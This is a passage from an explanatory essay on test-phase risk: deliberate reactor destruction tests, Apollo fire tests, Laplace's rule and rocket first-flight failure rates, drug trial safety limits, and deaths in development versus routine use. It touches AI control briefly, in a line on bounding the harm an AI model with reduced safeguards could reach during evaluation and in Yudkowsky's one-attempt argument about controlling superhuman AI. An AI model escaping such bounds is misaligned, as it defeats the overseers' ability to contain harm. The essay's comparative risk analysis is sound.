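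More relevant animals or cells could have revealed the danger of TGN1412 and fialuridine, but researchers identified the missing biology only after people had been hurt. A lower starting dose protects better against unknown differences between species because researchers can use it without knowing exactly what the animals lack. It protects less against slow damage, since a dose that seems safe for a month may still be toxic over six. It also has a drawback in gene therapy, where a patient given too little virus may gain nothing and may develop antibodies that rule out a second treatment. This gives doctors a reason to start with a high dose.

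In Shanghai, the monkeys had already shown liver damage and the girl was the only patient in the trial, so neither a better animal model nor a longer gap between patients would have been enough to protect her.

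## Experiments that caused the failure on purpose

Between 1954 and 1965, three American teams destroyed nuclear reactors on purpose. Each team triggered a runaway increase in power from a control point at least half a mile away and recorded it with instruments and cameras. The figures in the table come from the teams' reports.

| Test | Energy predicted | Energy released | Damage | Control point |
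|---|---|---|---|---|
| BORAX-I, Idaho, July 1954 | 80 megajoules | about 135 megajoules | most of the core melted, tank burst | half a mile |
| SPERT-I, Idaho, November 1962 | in line with milder tests | about 31 megajoules | core destroyed, vessel bulged | half a mile |
| KIWI-TNT, Nevada, January 1965 | a range that included the result | about 10,000 megajoules | whole reactor blown apart | about two miles |

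### BORAX-I

BORAX-I was an Argonne National Laboratory reactor in a tank open to the sky. Water in a reactor of this type slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission. When the water boils, steam pushes some of it out of the core, *k* falls and the power drops. In 1953 the team tested this protection by making the reactor critical at about one watt and using springs to shoot a control rod out of the core. The power rose steeply, the water boiled, and the power fell again before anyone intervened. The team shortened the period in steps until, at 5 milliseconds, the reactor threw water 30 feet into the air and bent its fuel plates.

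By 1954 Argonne was replacing the reactor, so losing it was acceptable. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Argonne's director, Walter Zinn, told the Atomic Energy Commission that the worst imaginable outcome was having to close the site for some weeks for decontamination. Dietrich reports in *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* that the team chose conditions in which the fuel should just begin to melt. They expected a reactor period of 2.0 to 2.5 milliseconds, an energy release of 80 megajoules, and melting in about 4 per cent of the fuel plates.

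Visitors came to watch the test on 22 July. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the crew feared that the rod might stick, so they ejected it with all the force they had. Most of the core melted. The pressure reached at least 6,000 pounds per square inch in a tank designed for 125. The explosion tore the tank apart, threw a one-ton control mechanism about 30 feet into the air and scattered pieces of fuel over 200 to 300 feet.

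BORAX-I released more energy than predicted, although the size of the excess is uncertain. The figure of 135 megajoules comes from a cobalt foil inside the core. Chemical analysis of a fuel plate outside the core gave 109 megajoules, and a temperature reading from the same plate gave 180. Even the lowest figure is more than a third above the forecast. The reactor exceeded the forecast even though its period, 2.6 milliseconds, was slightly longer than planned, which meant that its power rose more slowly than the team had intended.

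The 1953 team had made only a few runs with cool water, and Dietrich attributes the error to extrapolating from this "very meager" data. With the milder 1954 runs added, the energy of the final test fell roughly on the same line as the others. He had to subtract a fixed amount of energy from every run to get this fit, and he admits the amount was somewhat arbitrary.

The burst released 70 per cent more energy than forecast, but the share of the core that melted was more than ten times what the team had expected. One reason is that heat takes time to cross a fuel plate. In a slow burst the whole plate warms almost evenly, but with a period of 2.6 milliseconds the centre gets more than twice as hot as the surface. Only the surface makes steam, so the middle of the plate can melt before enough steam forms to stop the reaction. A modest error in predicting a cause can therefore lead to a large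 error in predicting the harm if a threshold such as a melting point lies between them.

### Why SL-1 still exploded

The government declassified Dietrich's report in August 1955, three years before SL-1 first went critical. Argonne had also designed SL-1, so the reactor's designers had access to the evidence of what a fast rod withdrawal could do. The SPERT project could provide less evidence before the SL-1 accident, because it ran its destructive test 22 months afterward. Its earlier tests were only milder power bursts, which ended on their own and did little damage.

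These experiments measured what happens after a rod comes out quickly, but not how likely that was in a reactor with a crew working on it. The BORAX-I team fitted a latch to prevent accidental ejection of the central rod, and during tests they moved the rods by remote control from half a mile away. The SL-1 crew had neither safeguard during maintenance.

The most likely explanation is that nobody turned the experimental result into a design or maintenance requirement. Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences*, a blog article on the explosion, gives the vessel's design pressure as 400 pounds per square inch, a small fraction of the pressure measured in BORAX-I. It would have been difficult to strengthen the vessel enough but simple to add a mechanical stop to the rod.

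The experiments may also have offered some reassurance. The BORAX tests had shown that designers could give a boiling-water reactor strong protection against sudden power rises. SL-1 was a boiling-water reactor, and its power burst did end on its own, but too late to save the crew.

### SPERT-I

Phillips Petroleum ran the SPERT reactors (Special Power Excursion Reactor Tests) for the Atomic Energy Commission. *Report of the SPERT I Destructive Test Program* (Miller, Sola and McCardell, 1964) explains that experimenters had plenty of data for reactor periods longer than about 8 milliseconds, where fuel plates only warped, and one violent result from BORAX-I at 2.6 milliseconds. They wanted to find out where between these two periods the destruction began.

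They worked up to it gradually, in 54 runs with the same type of core. At periods of 5.0 and 4.6 milliseconds, a few plates melted and fused. Melting spread to about 3 per cent of the core, but the pressures still followed the trend of the gentler runs. That trend suggested pressure would not become damaging until the period fell below about 2 milliseconds.

On 5 November 1962 the team ran the reactor at a period of 3.2 milliseconds. The power burst went much as they had expected and shut itself down. About 15 milliseconds after the power peaked, a jump in pressure demolished the core. *SPERT Project. Quarterly Technical Report, October-December 1962* puts the peak pressure at several thousand pounds per square inch, reached in less than a thousandth of a second. Miller and colleagues write that the explosion was "qualitatively absent in all previous tests and was in that sense not predictable".

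The team knew that widespread melting might start a new process, and according to an earlier quarterly report, they expected violent effects at shorter periods. But they could not tell from the earlier runs where the change would come.

The researchers think the explosion probably began when melting plates trapped some water between them. The water overheated and burst into steam, which scattered hot metal into the surrounding water and produced more steam. Aluminium also reacted with the water and released about 4 megajoules, probably after the fuel had begun to break up. The evidence did not show what started the process. Still, the experiment separated the nuclear burst from the steam explosion, which Dietrich could not do because the two had overlapped in BORAX-I, and so it offered a possible explanation for the violence of that earlier test.

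Less than 0.7 per cent of the core's radioactive fission products escaped into the air, and staff could enter the area to look at the reactor about four hours later.

### KIWI-TNT

The KIWI reactors were prototypes for a nuclear rocket engine. Safety planners needed to know what a runaway reactor would do on a launch pad, and whether a runaway could break up a used reactor in space. Their calculations depended on how graphite behaves at 4,000 to 4,500°C, because the core had to get that hot before vapour could blow it apart. No laboratory could reproduce those conditions over the few thousandths of a second that mattered. According to Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Description of the Kiwi-TNT Excursion and Related Experiments*, only a full-scale test could provide the information.

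The engineers saved money by using rejected fuel elements and obsolete parts. They altered the motors of the twelve control drums, rotating cylinders used in place of control rods, so that the drums would turn nearly 100 times faster than normal. With the drums fully turned, the reactor would be 7.3 dollars (a unit of reactivity) above prompt critical.

On 12 January 1965 the reactor went through 3.1 × 10²⁰ fissions. At about 200 million electronvolts each, they released roughly 10,000 megajoules, more than 70 times the energy of the BORAX-I burst. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory says the 1965 burst was within the predicted limits. *Time*'s "Nuclear Energy Destruction on Jackass Flats" reports that a Los Alamos scientist said it matched the calculations almost exactly.

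The magazine also wrongly reported that all the graphite and uranium had turned to vapour. Staff found identifiable pieces of fuel on the test cart, mapped fragments across the surrounding ground and recovered all 13 steel rods they had placed in the core to measure fissions.

The three pressure sensors inside the core gave no usable readings, probably because radiation upset their electronics, and sensors 5 and 30 feet away behaved erratically. The team therefore had to judge the explosive force, one of the main things they had wanted to measure, from other evidence, such as film, the movement of the core and pressure readings at 100 feet. The test had destroyed the only unit, so they could not repeat it with better instruments.

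### Burning the Apollo cabin

After the Apollo 1 crew died in a cabin fire, NASA used deliberate fires to decide whether to keep using pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad. It wanted to keep pure oxygen in flight because a two-gas system would have been heavier and more complicated, and could have given the astronauts decompression sickness (the bends) if the cabin suddenly lost pressure. In January 1968 it said that it would change to air on the ground if full-scale flammability tests showed a need (NASA, 1968). For these tests, engineers lit fires in a full-size cabin fitted with the new, less combustible materials.

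That March NASA chose a launch-pad mixture of 60 per cent oxygen and 40 per cent nitrogen, according to Popular Science's *Why Did NASA Still Use Pure Oxygen After the Apollo 1 Fire?*. Max Faget, who helped design the American space capsules, had proposed diluting the oxygen with nitrogen or helium. NASA preferred nitrogen because there was less doubt about its effect on the equipment. The astronauts would still breathe pure oxygen in their suits, and the cabin would release the mixture during the climb and refill with oxygen. Since NASA had made any change depend on the tests, its decision suggests that even the refitted cabin burned too readily in pure oxygen at launch-pad pressure.

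The compromise mixture would contain about 10 pounds per square inch of oxygen at the pressure used in the fatal rehearsal, compared with 16.7 in the rehearsal itself, 5 in orbit and about 3 in ordinary air. The cabin's safety therefore still depended on controlling combustible materials. NASA could have burned a mock-up before 1967, but its officials had not expected a fire.

### The limits of the method

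Causing a failure on purpose can reveal unexpected consequences, as it did with BORAX-I and SPERT-I, but in both cases the team had chosen the rod ejection that started the power burst. Shooting rods out of a core would not have revealed that leaking pump fluid could block the cooling channels of the Sodium Reactor Experiment. One destroyed reactor also cannot show how often a failure will occur or how a different design will behave. The SPERT-I result applied to fuel plates clad in aluminium, and Phillips Petroleum later planned another destructive series with a different core.

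Causing a failure on purpose is also acceptable only if the worst outcome would be tolerable even when the forecast is wrong. BORAX-I met this condition. Dietrich estimated that all the fission products from the burst would have given a person 1,500 feet away, shielded only by air, about 0.14 roentgen, hundreds of times less than the dose that causes radiation sickness. The forecast of the energy was wrong by 70 per cent, but this made no difference to anyone's safety. The wind reversed about two hours after the test, and the reading on a monitor elsewhere on the Idaho site rose to about five times normal, which was also harmless.

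For the later SPERT-I series, Phillips Petroleum assumed complete destruction of the core and unfavourable weather, and concluded that the public would still face no significant hazard. That limit on the harm did not depend on a forecast of how much of the core would survive. Castle Bravo had a fallout forecast but no such limit. An evaluation of an AI model with reduced safeguards needs a similar limit, which depends on what the model can reach from inside the test.

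## Why first tests carry more risk, and which risks they miss

An untried device is more likely to fail than one with a long record, and probability theory gives a rough measure of the difference. The theory also explains how a technology can pass all its tests and still injure hundreds of people in general use.

### Laplace's rule

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has always risen before. His method works for any trial that either succeeds or fails. Let *p* be the unknown chance of failure on each trial, and suppose that it never changes. Someone with no prior knowledge treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the expected chance of failure on the first trial is 1/2. A device passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a run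 of successes makes high values of *p* less believable. Averaging *p* with these weights, over the range from 0 to 1, gives:

chance of failure on the next trial = ∫*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

The chance that the next trial fails is 1/2 before any trials, 1/12 after ten successes and about 1/1,000 after a thousand. After *n* trials with *f* failures, it is (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

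Engineers use this rule because dividing zero failures by five tests gives a failure rate of zero, which nobody should believe. Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, a review for reliability engineers, notes that many modern systems do not fail during testing, which makes their risk hard to quantify with classical statistics. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies Laplace's estimate to detection failures in self-driving cars and calls the starting value of 1/2 generally conservative. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, accepts the estimate for rockets that have flown at least twice. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) describes it as one hypothetical failure in two hypothetical flights, updated with the rocket's real record.

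The rule fits engineered systems imperfectly. Engineers always know something about a device they have designed, and *p* changes because they modify the device after each failure. The record of new rockets gives some idea of how much these differences matter.

### How often new rockets fail

*First flight facts*, an article in the online magazine The Space Review, counts 29 rockets of genuinely new design that first flew between January 1980 and March 2002. Fourteen of those first flights failed, or 48 per cent, almost exactly Laplace's starting value of one half. The match is partly luck, because experienced companies failed on 33 per cent of their first flights and newcomers on 73 per cent. One half is therefore a fair guess only for someone who knows nothing about the builder. The FAA's figures for much the same period are similar, with 5 failures in 18 launches for experienced developers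 and 8 in 11 for newcomers.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as new. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) also counts existing rockets as new if they had a significant change, such as a new engine or upper stage. For American rockets whose builders already had at least five successful launches, it found 15 failures in 151 first and second flights, or about 1 in 10.

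Most other counts of first flights give a failure rate closer to one half. An article in The Space Review that went back to Sputnik found that 21 of 48 rocket families failed on their first attempt to reach orbit. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which advises the US government on launches, counted four failures among 11 small rockets. According to Seradata's *Maiden flights are becoming more reliable*, half the first flights of brand-new rockets had failed since 1990, but only three of ten had failed since 2000. That improvement could be chance, because a true failure rate of one half would produce three or fewer failures in ten about one time in six.

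Kulu's *Small Launchers* (2025) still puts the failure rate at roughly half. In 2025, the German rocket Spectrum and the Australian Eris both failed within about half a minute of lift-off. Three larger rockets, New Glenn, Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A, reached orbit on their first flights that year, according to *12 times rockets and spacecraft crashed and burned in 2025* (2025).

The table gives the estimated chance of failure on the next flight for a rocket that has never failed. Cross and Vesely's figures are for a hypothetical two-stage rocket from an experienced builder. They calculated the starting value by adding up the early failure rates of the rocket's parts.

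| Successful flights so far | Laplace's rule | FAA reference value | Cross and Vesely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | taken from similar rockets | 13% |
| 2 | 25% | 28% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 14% | 14% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 8% | 7% | 1.3% |

Cross and Vesely's estimates are much lower than Laplace's but fall in a similar way. Under Laplace's rule the chance goes from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3 and then 1 in 4, while theirs goes from 1 in 7 to 1 in 14 and then 1 in 21. Laplace's rule therefore seems to describe how the risk falls better than how high it is. In practice, new rockets failed at least twice as often as the worldwide average of 6 per cent throughout their first eight launches, according to The Space Review.

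### Why reliability improves

Laplace's rule assumes that the device stays the same while the observer learns more about it. Real rockets also improve, because engineers find and correct faults. After analysing more than 800 American and European launches, the Aerospace Corporation named this improvement, which it calls reliability growth, as one of the most significant factors in launch reliability.

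New companies had failure rates of 73 per cent on the first flight, 57 per cent on the second and 33 per cent on the third. The third-flight rate is lower partly because many companies did not survive a second failure, which removed the weakest.

Engineers can also remove faults before the first flight. Cross and Vesely suggest that if a programme found and fixed every hidden defect in advance, its first flight would be as reliable as one that followed ten successes. They also estimated that using boosters and upper-stage engines with a good record would reduce their hypothetical rocket's chance of failure on its first flight from 13.4 to about 9 per cent.

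Ordinary risk models tend to underestimate early failures because they describe a mature rocket. A new rocket may still have design errors, poor quality control and installation mistakes, and its builders have seldom been able to test the whole system together. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft guidance document, adds that real reliability is typically far below the designers' target until a system is very mature. It notes that companies that prefer to launch early and learn from failures have generally lost more of their first vehicles than traditional government programmes.

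A part that works reliably in the conditions engineers have tried can fail outside them. The FAA's example is the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, whose rubber seals had leaked hot gas more often in cold weather. In January 1986 NASA launched the shuttle Challenger on an unusually cold morning, a seal failed, and all seven people aboard died. NASA had made a similar mistake with its wiring tests before the Apollo 1 fire.

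Other faults appear only when parts work together. Six of the 15 failures Cross and Vesely examined involved the separation of rocket stages or of the cover that protects the payload, and three more involved upper-stage engines. These events are hard to reproduce on the ground because engineers cannot easily combine a near vacuum with the motion of a rocket in flight.

Early accidents with reactors and spacecraft also caused harm because safeguards were often missing and people such as Louis Slotin and the SL-1 crew worked close to the device. Working farther away would have saved their lives, though it would not have made either accident less likely.

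### What successful tests can miss

A test programme with no failures does not rule out rare ones. If a drug causes a serious reaction in a fraction *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. A trial with no cases therefore rules out only rates above about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence.

If 3,000 patients take the drug and none has the reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If a million people then use the drug, about 1,000 could be harmed. Laplace's rule gives a lower estimate of 1 in 3,002, or about 330 people in a million, because it averages over all possible rates instead of setting an upper limit.

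If a reaction affects 1 patient in 10,000, there is about a three in four chance that no one in this trial would have it, and it would then harm about 100 of the million users. The trial would need 30,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. Doctors might still not recognise that case as a reaction to the drug if people also develop the same illness without it.

Adding patients to a trial does little to reveal harm that develops slowly. A six-month trial gives no direct information about the fifth year of treatment, whether it has 300 participants or 30,000. The early trials of fialuridine missed its delayed toxicity because they were too short.

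The same problem arises with aircraft, which may make perhaps a thousand test flights before certification. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), the Airbus A320 family had by then made more than 62 million flights. Under Laplace's assumptions, the chance that *n* successes will be followed by *m* more in a row is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After a thousand safe flights, the chance of another thousand is about 1 in 2, and the chance of another 62 million is about 1 in 62,000.

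Regulators therefore need other evidence, such as analysis of the design, but only enough to be confident about perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than the aircraft type's whole life. Those flights then support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. This gradual approach works only if people can bear a failure in the first small fleet and the fault is one that can appear there.

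### Chance of failure and size of failure

The FAA defines risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by its consequences. A first test usually has a high probability of failure, but the consequences depend on how much harm the device can do at the scale of the test.

A drug can harm only the people who take it. If each of eight volunteers in a first trial had an even chance of serious injury, the drug would injure four of them on average. A side effect that injured 1 in 1,000 users would injure 1,000 people among a million, although each user's risk would be 500 times lower. Testing is therefore the most dangerous period for an individual participant, but the largest drug disasters are likely to come during routine use.

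A bomb releases its full energy the first time it works, as in the Castle Bravo test. The first reactors of a new type are usually small, so testing them carries less risk than testing a bomb. A new rocket carries a full load of fuel on its first flight, but launch sites keep people away, so a failure usually destroys only the rocket and its cargo.

Safety planners can account for the size of the harm even when they know little about the chance of failure. The FAA's draft guidance describes a rocket whose failures seem equally likely during its first and second stages, give or take ten percentage points. The cautious planner should assume that 60 per cent of failures happen during the first stage when launching from Vandenberg in California, where that stage puts more people at risk, and during the second stage when launching from Cape Canaveral in Florida, where that one is the greater danger.

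A first test concentrates catastrophic risk only if the device has its full destructive power during the test and nothing protects people from it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that humanity will get only one attempt at controlling a superhuman AI, and his argument depends on a similar condition.

### Chicago Pile-1

The first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was dangerous from the day it started, but its builders avoided an accident by taking small steps and checking their predictions. It consisted of about 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide among 330 tonnes of graphite blocks, under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the reactor's first run to show the value of understanding a danger before encountering it.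 The book argues against building superhuman AI.

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team first measured smaller piles that could not sustain a chain reaction. On 2 December 1942, they withdrew the last control rod from the full-sized pile in stages. After each stage, Fermi calculated where the neutron count should level off and compared his answer with the instrument readings. He then ordered the rod out another 12 inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before he shut the reactor down. The multiplication factor *k* had reached 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical.

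Working in small steps succeeded for Fermi because he knew from theory where the pile's behaviour would change, and the neutron count rose smoothly as he approached that point, which gave him warning. Delayed neutrons also left him minutes to act. The SPERT-I team worked in small steps too, but they had no theory that could predict at what point the steam explosion would occur.

Fermi's steps made an accident less likely but would not have limited its size. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had wanted the experiment outside the city, but construction of the building there fell behind. The supplement acknowledges that Fermi could have been wrong and that an unknown effect that raised *k* at higher power might have left part of Chicago uninhabitable. This seems too pessimistic for a single brief burst, since BORAX-I's burst in 1954 produced very little radiation a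 few hundred metres away. A prolonged fire in the graphite could have been much worse, and nobody in 1942 had the measurements to settle the question.

### Perrow and Wildavsky on trial and error

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody expects, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. Several minor faults can then combine into a disaster. Engineers cannot test all the possible combinations, and each new safety device adds more of them. At Fermi 1, for example, a plate installed for safety blocked the coolant.

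Perrow thought nuclear power had avoided more serious accidents partly because large plants had not been running for long. The 3/*n* limit rests on the same reasoning. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricting some other technologies, such as genetic engineering, and improving the rest.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to the demand that people prove a technology safe before trying it, because many dangers become known only through use. The demand also harms people who are easily overlooked, such as patients who die before a useful drug is approved. He generally favored many small trials and a strong ability to recover from mistakes, which he called resilience, over trying to foresee every danger. He accepted prevention when people could predict a danger reliably.

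Perrow's theory explains why a safety device can cause an accident, but it gives no accident rate, so it is compatible with one disaster in ten years or one in a thousand. The rocket record fits Wildavsky's view fairly well, since builders lost many early vehicles and the survivors became more reliable. But his approach requires early mistakes that are small enough to survive and clear enough for people to learn the right lesson. The hydrogen bomb tests met neither condition, because planners drew the wrong lesson from Ivy Mike's missing fallout and the next large test was Bravo.

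## How deaths divide between development and routine use

Far more people have died in passenger aircraft and from approved medicines than in the testing of either, but the death rate per flight or per participant can be higher in testing. For spacecraft, reactors and nuclear weapons, which phase had more deaths depends on how one classifies a few large events.

### Passenger aircraft

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers jet airliners since 1959, apart from those built in China, the Soviet Union and its successor states. By the end of 2025, 29,955 people had died aboard passenger flights and another 190 aboard flights for maintenance tests, delivery, training and demonstrations.

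The 190 deaths are a poor measure of the toll of development, because airlines make many such flights in aircraft types already in service. Boeing also leaves out accidents in experimental flight tests. Seven people died testing the prototype BAC One-Eleven in 1963, and seven more died in an Airbus A330 during certification work in 1994.

A rough calculation suggests that test flights are much more dangerous than ordinary ones. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures, or about one in 1.5 million. Its list includes about 45 types of airliner. If each type made a thousand test flights, these two crashes alone would give a rate of about one in 22,000, roughly 70 times higher. The number of test flights is a guess, but the true number would have to be roughly 70 times larger to reverse the comparison.

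Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within two years of the type's entry into service, killing 346 people. The crashes count as routine use, although a design fault contributed to both and better testing might have revealed it.

### Crewed spaceflight

The FAA's *U.S. Human Space Flight Safety Record* (2025) lists 20 people who died or were seriously injured on 419 flights up to 20 December 2025. Sixteen of them died: 14 on the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, one in the X-15 rocket plane in 1967, and one in a test flight of SpaceShipTwo in 2014. The FAA excludes the three Apollo 1 deaths because nobody intended to launch that day. Adding them gives five deaths in development and 14 on the shuttle.

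The shuttle deaths could be counted under either development or routine use. In July 1982, after only four flights, President Reagan declared that the shuttle would be "fully operational" from its next flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives two reasons for this, neither of which was evidence of safety: NASA wanted quick approval for a space station, which would not come while the shuttle was still in development, and it faced competition from the European Ariane rocket for satellite launches.

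The Board concluded that the shuttle was still in its early flight-test stage. By the end of 1985, preparing a shuttle for its next flight took an average of 67 days, compared with the 10 working days NASA had projected. In *Implications for the Future of Human Space Flight* (2003), the Board extended this judgement to all human spaceflight, which it said "must be viewed as a developmental activity". On that view, all 19 deaths occurred in development.

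Two of the 131 shuttle flights after it was declared operational ended in disaster, or one in 66, compared with one in 169 for the X-15 and one in 20 for SpaceShipTwo. These rates do not show whether testing is more dangerous than routine use, because with so few accidents, chance could explain much of the difference. The X-15's designers could also raise its speed gradually, while a rocket bound for orbit must reach about 17,500 miles per hour on its first successful flight.

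The count also depends on where spaceflight ends. Including military missiles would add dozens of development deaths from the Nedelin explosion of 1960 alone.

### Medicines

Phase 1 trials, the earliest stage of testing in people, include first-in-human trials and other small studies, such as tests of how the body absorbs a drug. Healio (2015) describes the largest of the pooled studies considered here, in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues examined 394 Pfizer trials from 2004 to 2011, none of which tested cancer drugs. Among 11,028 healthy participants, nobody died or had a life-threatening reaction. There were 34 serious adverse events, about three per thousand participants. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, reports that half of these events had no link to the drugs or study procedures.

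None of the 11,028 people died, but by the 3/*n* rule the death rate could still be as high as about one in 3,700. More than 100,000 healthy people join such trials worldwide each year, so a rate near that limit could mean about 27 deaths a year. Far fewer deaths are publicly known, which suggests that the true risk is well below the limit, although companies may not have disclosed every death.

Smaller studies set weaker limits. Jung, Braun and Wensing (2020), in *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies*, pooled 12 Bayer studies in which 370 men received the active drug. Even if none had died, a group that size would rule out only death rates above about one in 120. Barton, Cohen and Bush pooled 65 British trials with 3,194 participants, which would lower that limit to about one in 1,100. Both teams studied trials run by their own companies or units.

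Emanuel's team warned against applying its results to other kinds of phase 1 trial, especially those of biological drugs. The London trial of TGN1412 tested a biological drug. Results from a sample dominated by ordinary chemical drugs may therefore be of little use for judging the most unusual ones.

The risk is also much higher when the participants are seriously ill. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology*, a review of 170 trials with 4,604 children, estimated that drug reactions killed 2.09 per cent of them. That rate is more than 70 times the limit for Pfizer's healthy volunteers. Doctors and parents may accept the risk because the children have cancer and about one in ten responded to treatment.

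Estimates of deaths from approved drugs are less certain. In a 1998 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jason Lazarou and colleagues combined 39 hospital studies and estimated that adverse reactions killed about 106,000 hospital patients in the United States in 1994, with a range of 76,000 to 137,000. They excluded mistakes in giving the drugs. Critics objected that the studies differed widely and included few deaths, so multiplying by 33 million admissions would turn a small error in the death rate into a large error in the total.

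Lazarou's estimate implies that drug reactions killed 0.32 per cent of hospital patients, over ten times the limit for Pfizer's volunteers. Hospital patients are often old and ill and take several drugs at once, while phase 1 volunteers are healthy and receive low doses for a short time, so the difference does not mean that approved drugs are more dangerous than untried ones.

### Nuclear weapons

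The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Few deaths from nuclear testing are documented, but fallout from more than 500 atmospheric tests between 1945 and 1980 may have caused far more than those few. These deaths can only be estimated, because a cancer caused by fallout cannot be distinguished from any other.

Researchers usually estimate deaths from fallout by multiplying the estimated radiation dose each population received by a risk per unit of dose. A common figure is a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert. If a billion people each received a thousandth of a sievert, this method would predict 50,000 deaths. The risk figure is based largely on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of whom received much larger doses. Applying it to fallout assumes that risk is proportional to dose, with no safe level. If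 this is wrong at very low doses, the total could be much too high or too low.

The published totals differ mainly in whom and what they cover:

- The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed a federal study that put excess deaths from fallout at about 11,000, for the American population.
- IEER's *About Eighty Thousand Cancers in the United States* (2002), from an independent research institute, estimated 80,000 cancers among people who lived in or were born in the country between 1951 and 2000, well over 15,000 of them fatal.
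- Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* gives at least two million additional cancer deaths worldwide.
- AFP's *They poisoned us* (2026), on the same Norwegian report, gives at least four million premature deaths, because it includes other diseases as well as cancer.

Early American figures were incomplete. The National Academies noted that the government's 1997 study covered only iodine-131, a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid gland, and only fallout from tests in Nevada.

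The death estimates also depend on the details of the calculation. For thyroid cancer, IEER took about 50,000 cases, the geometric mean of a range from 11,000 to 212,000, and assumed that 5 per cent of patients would die. That gives about 2,500 deaths, but the ends of the range give 550 and 10,600. The National Academies' summary attributes most of the federal study's 11,000 deaths to thyroid cancer. At a 5 per cent death rate, that would require more than 110,000 cases, over twice IEER's central figure.

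The global estimates are harder to check. Two million deaths among perhaps ten billion people is one in 5,000, and because cancer causes about one death in six worldwide, no survey of death records could detect such a small increase. AFP reports that hundreds of thousands of people "are known to have already died" from test-related illnesses, but "known" is too strong for a number that must rest largely on calculation. IEER and Norwegian People's Aid campaign for compensation or disarmament, which is a reason to examine their assumptions but not to dismiss their results.

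On the global estimate, nuclear testing has caused or will cause more deaths than the wartime bombings. The bombings killed 55,000 to 105,000 people per explosion, compared with about 4,000 for an atmospheric test. Most of the test deaths were not accidents, because governments knew that the explosions would spread radioactive material. The Hiroshima bombing is also hard to classify as routine use, because nobody had tested the bomb's design before the attack.

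### Reactors and the Chernobyl decision

The development total is the 12 deaths that McLaughlin and colleagues list for critical experiments and small reactors, including the three at SL-1. Two of the 12, Daghlian and Slotin, were handling a bomb core, so their deaths could count under weapons instead. The total for routine use depends almost entirely on Chernobyl.

On 26 April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor used a planned maintenance shutdown to test whether the turbine, as it slowed, could power the cooling pumps for the minute or so before the backup generators took over. Earlier attempts had failed. The power fell much lower than planned, and the operators raised it again by withdrawing most of the control rods. They had also disabled several automatic protections. When they pressed the shutdown button, the graphite tips on the rods briefly increased the reaction near the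 bottom of the core, and the power surge destroyed the reactor. Two workers died within hours, and 28 more died of radiation sickness within months. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people, using much the same method as the fallout estimates.

Chernobyl counts as routine use because the reactor was already in commercial service. The main argument for counting it as development is that the operators had removed protections for an experiment, as the staff at NRX and the Westinghouse reactor had done. But the radioactive material that escaped had built up during more than two years of routine operation.

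If Chernobyl counts as routine use, development accounts for 12 of 42 early deaths, or 29 per cent. Counting it as development raises that share to 100 per cent, because no other commercial power reactor is known to have killed anyone through acute radiation sickness. With projected cancer deaths included, the same change raises the share from 0.3 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

Rates also depend on which deaths one includes. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so Chernobyl's early deaths amount to 1.5 per thousand reactor-years. Experimental reactors, with 12 deaths, would need 8,000 reactor-years of operation to match that rate. Critical experiments usually lasted minutes or hours, so development was probably more dangerous on this measure. Including the 4,000 projected deaths raises the commercial rate to 200 per thousand reactor-years. Experimental reactors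 would need only 60 reactor-years to match that rate, and they have run for much longer, so their rate is lower.

### The totals and rates side by side

| Technology | Deaths in development | Deaths in routine use | Doubtful classification | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed spaceflight (US) | 5 | 14 | shuttle may still have been in testing | FAA; Columbia Accident Investigation Board |
| Nuclear reactors | 12 | 30 early; up to 4,000 projected | Chernobyl was a test at a working plant | McLaughlin and colleagues; Chernobyl Forum |
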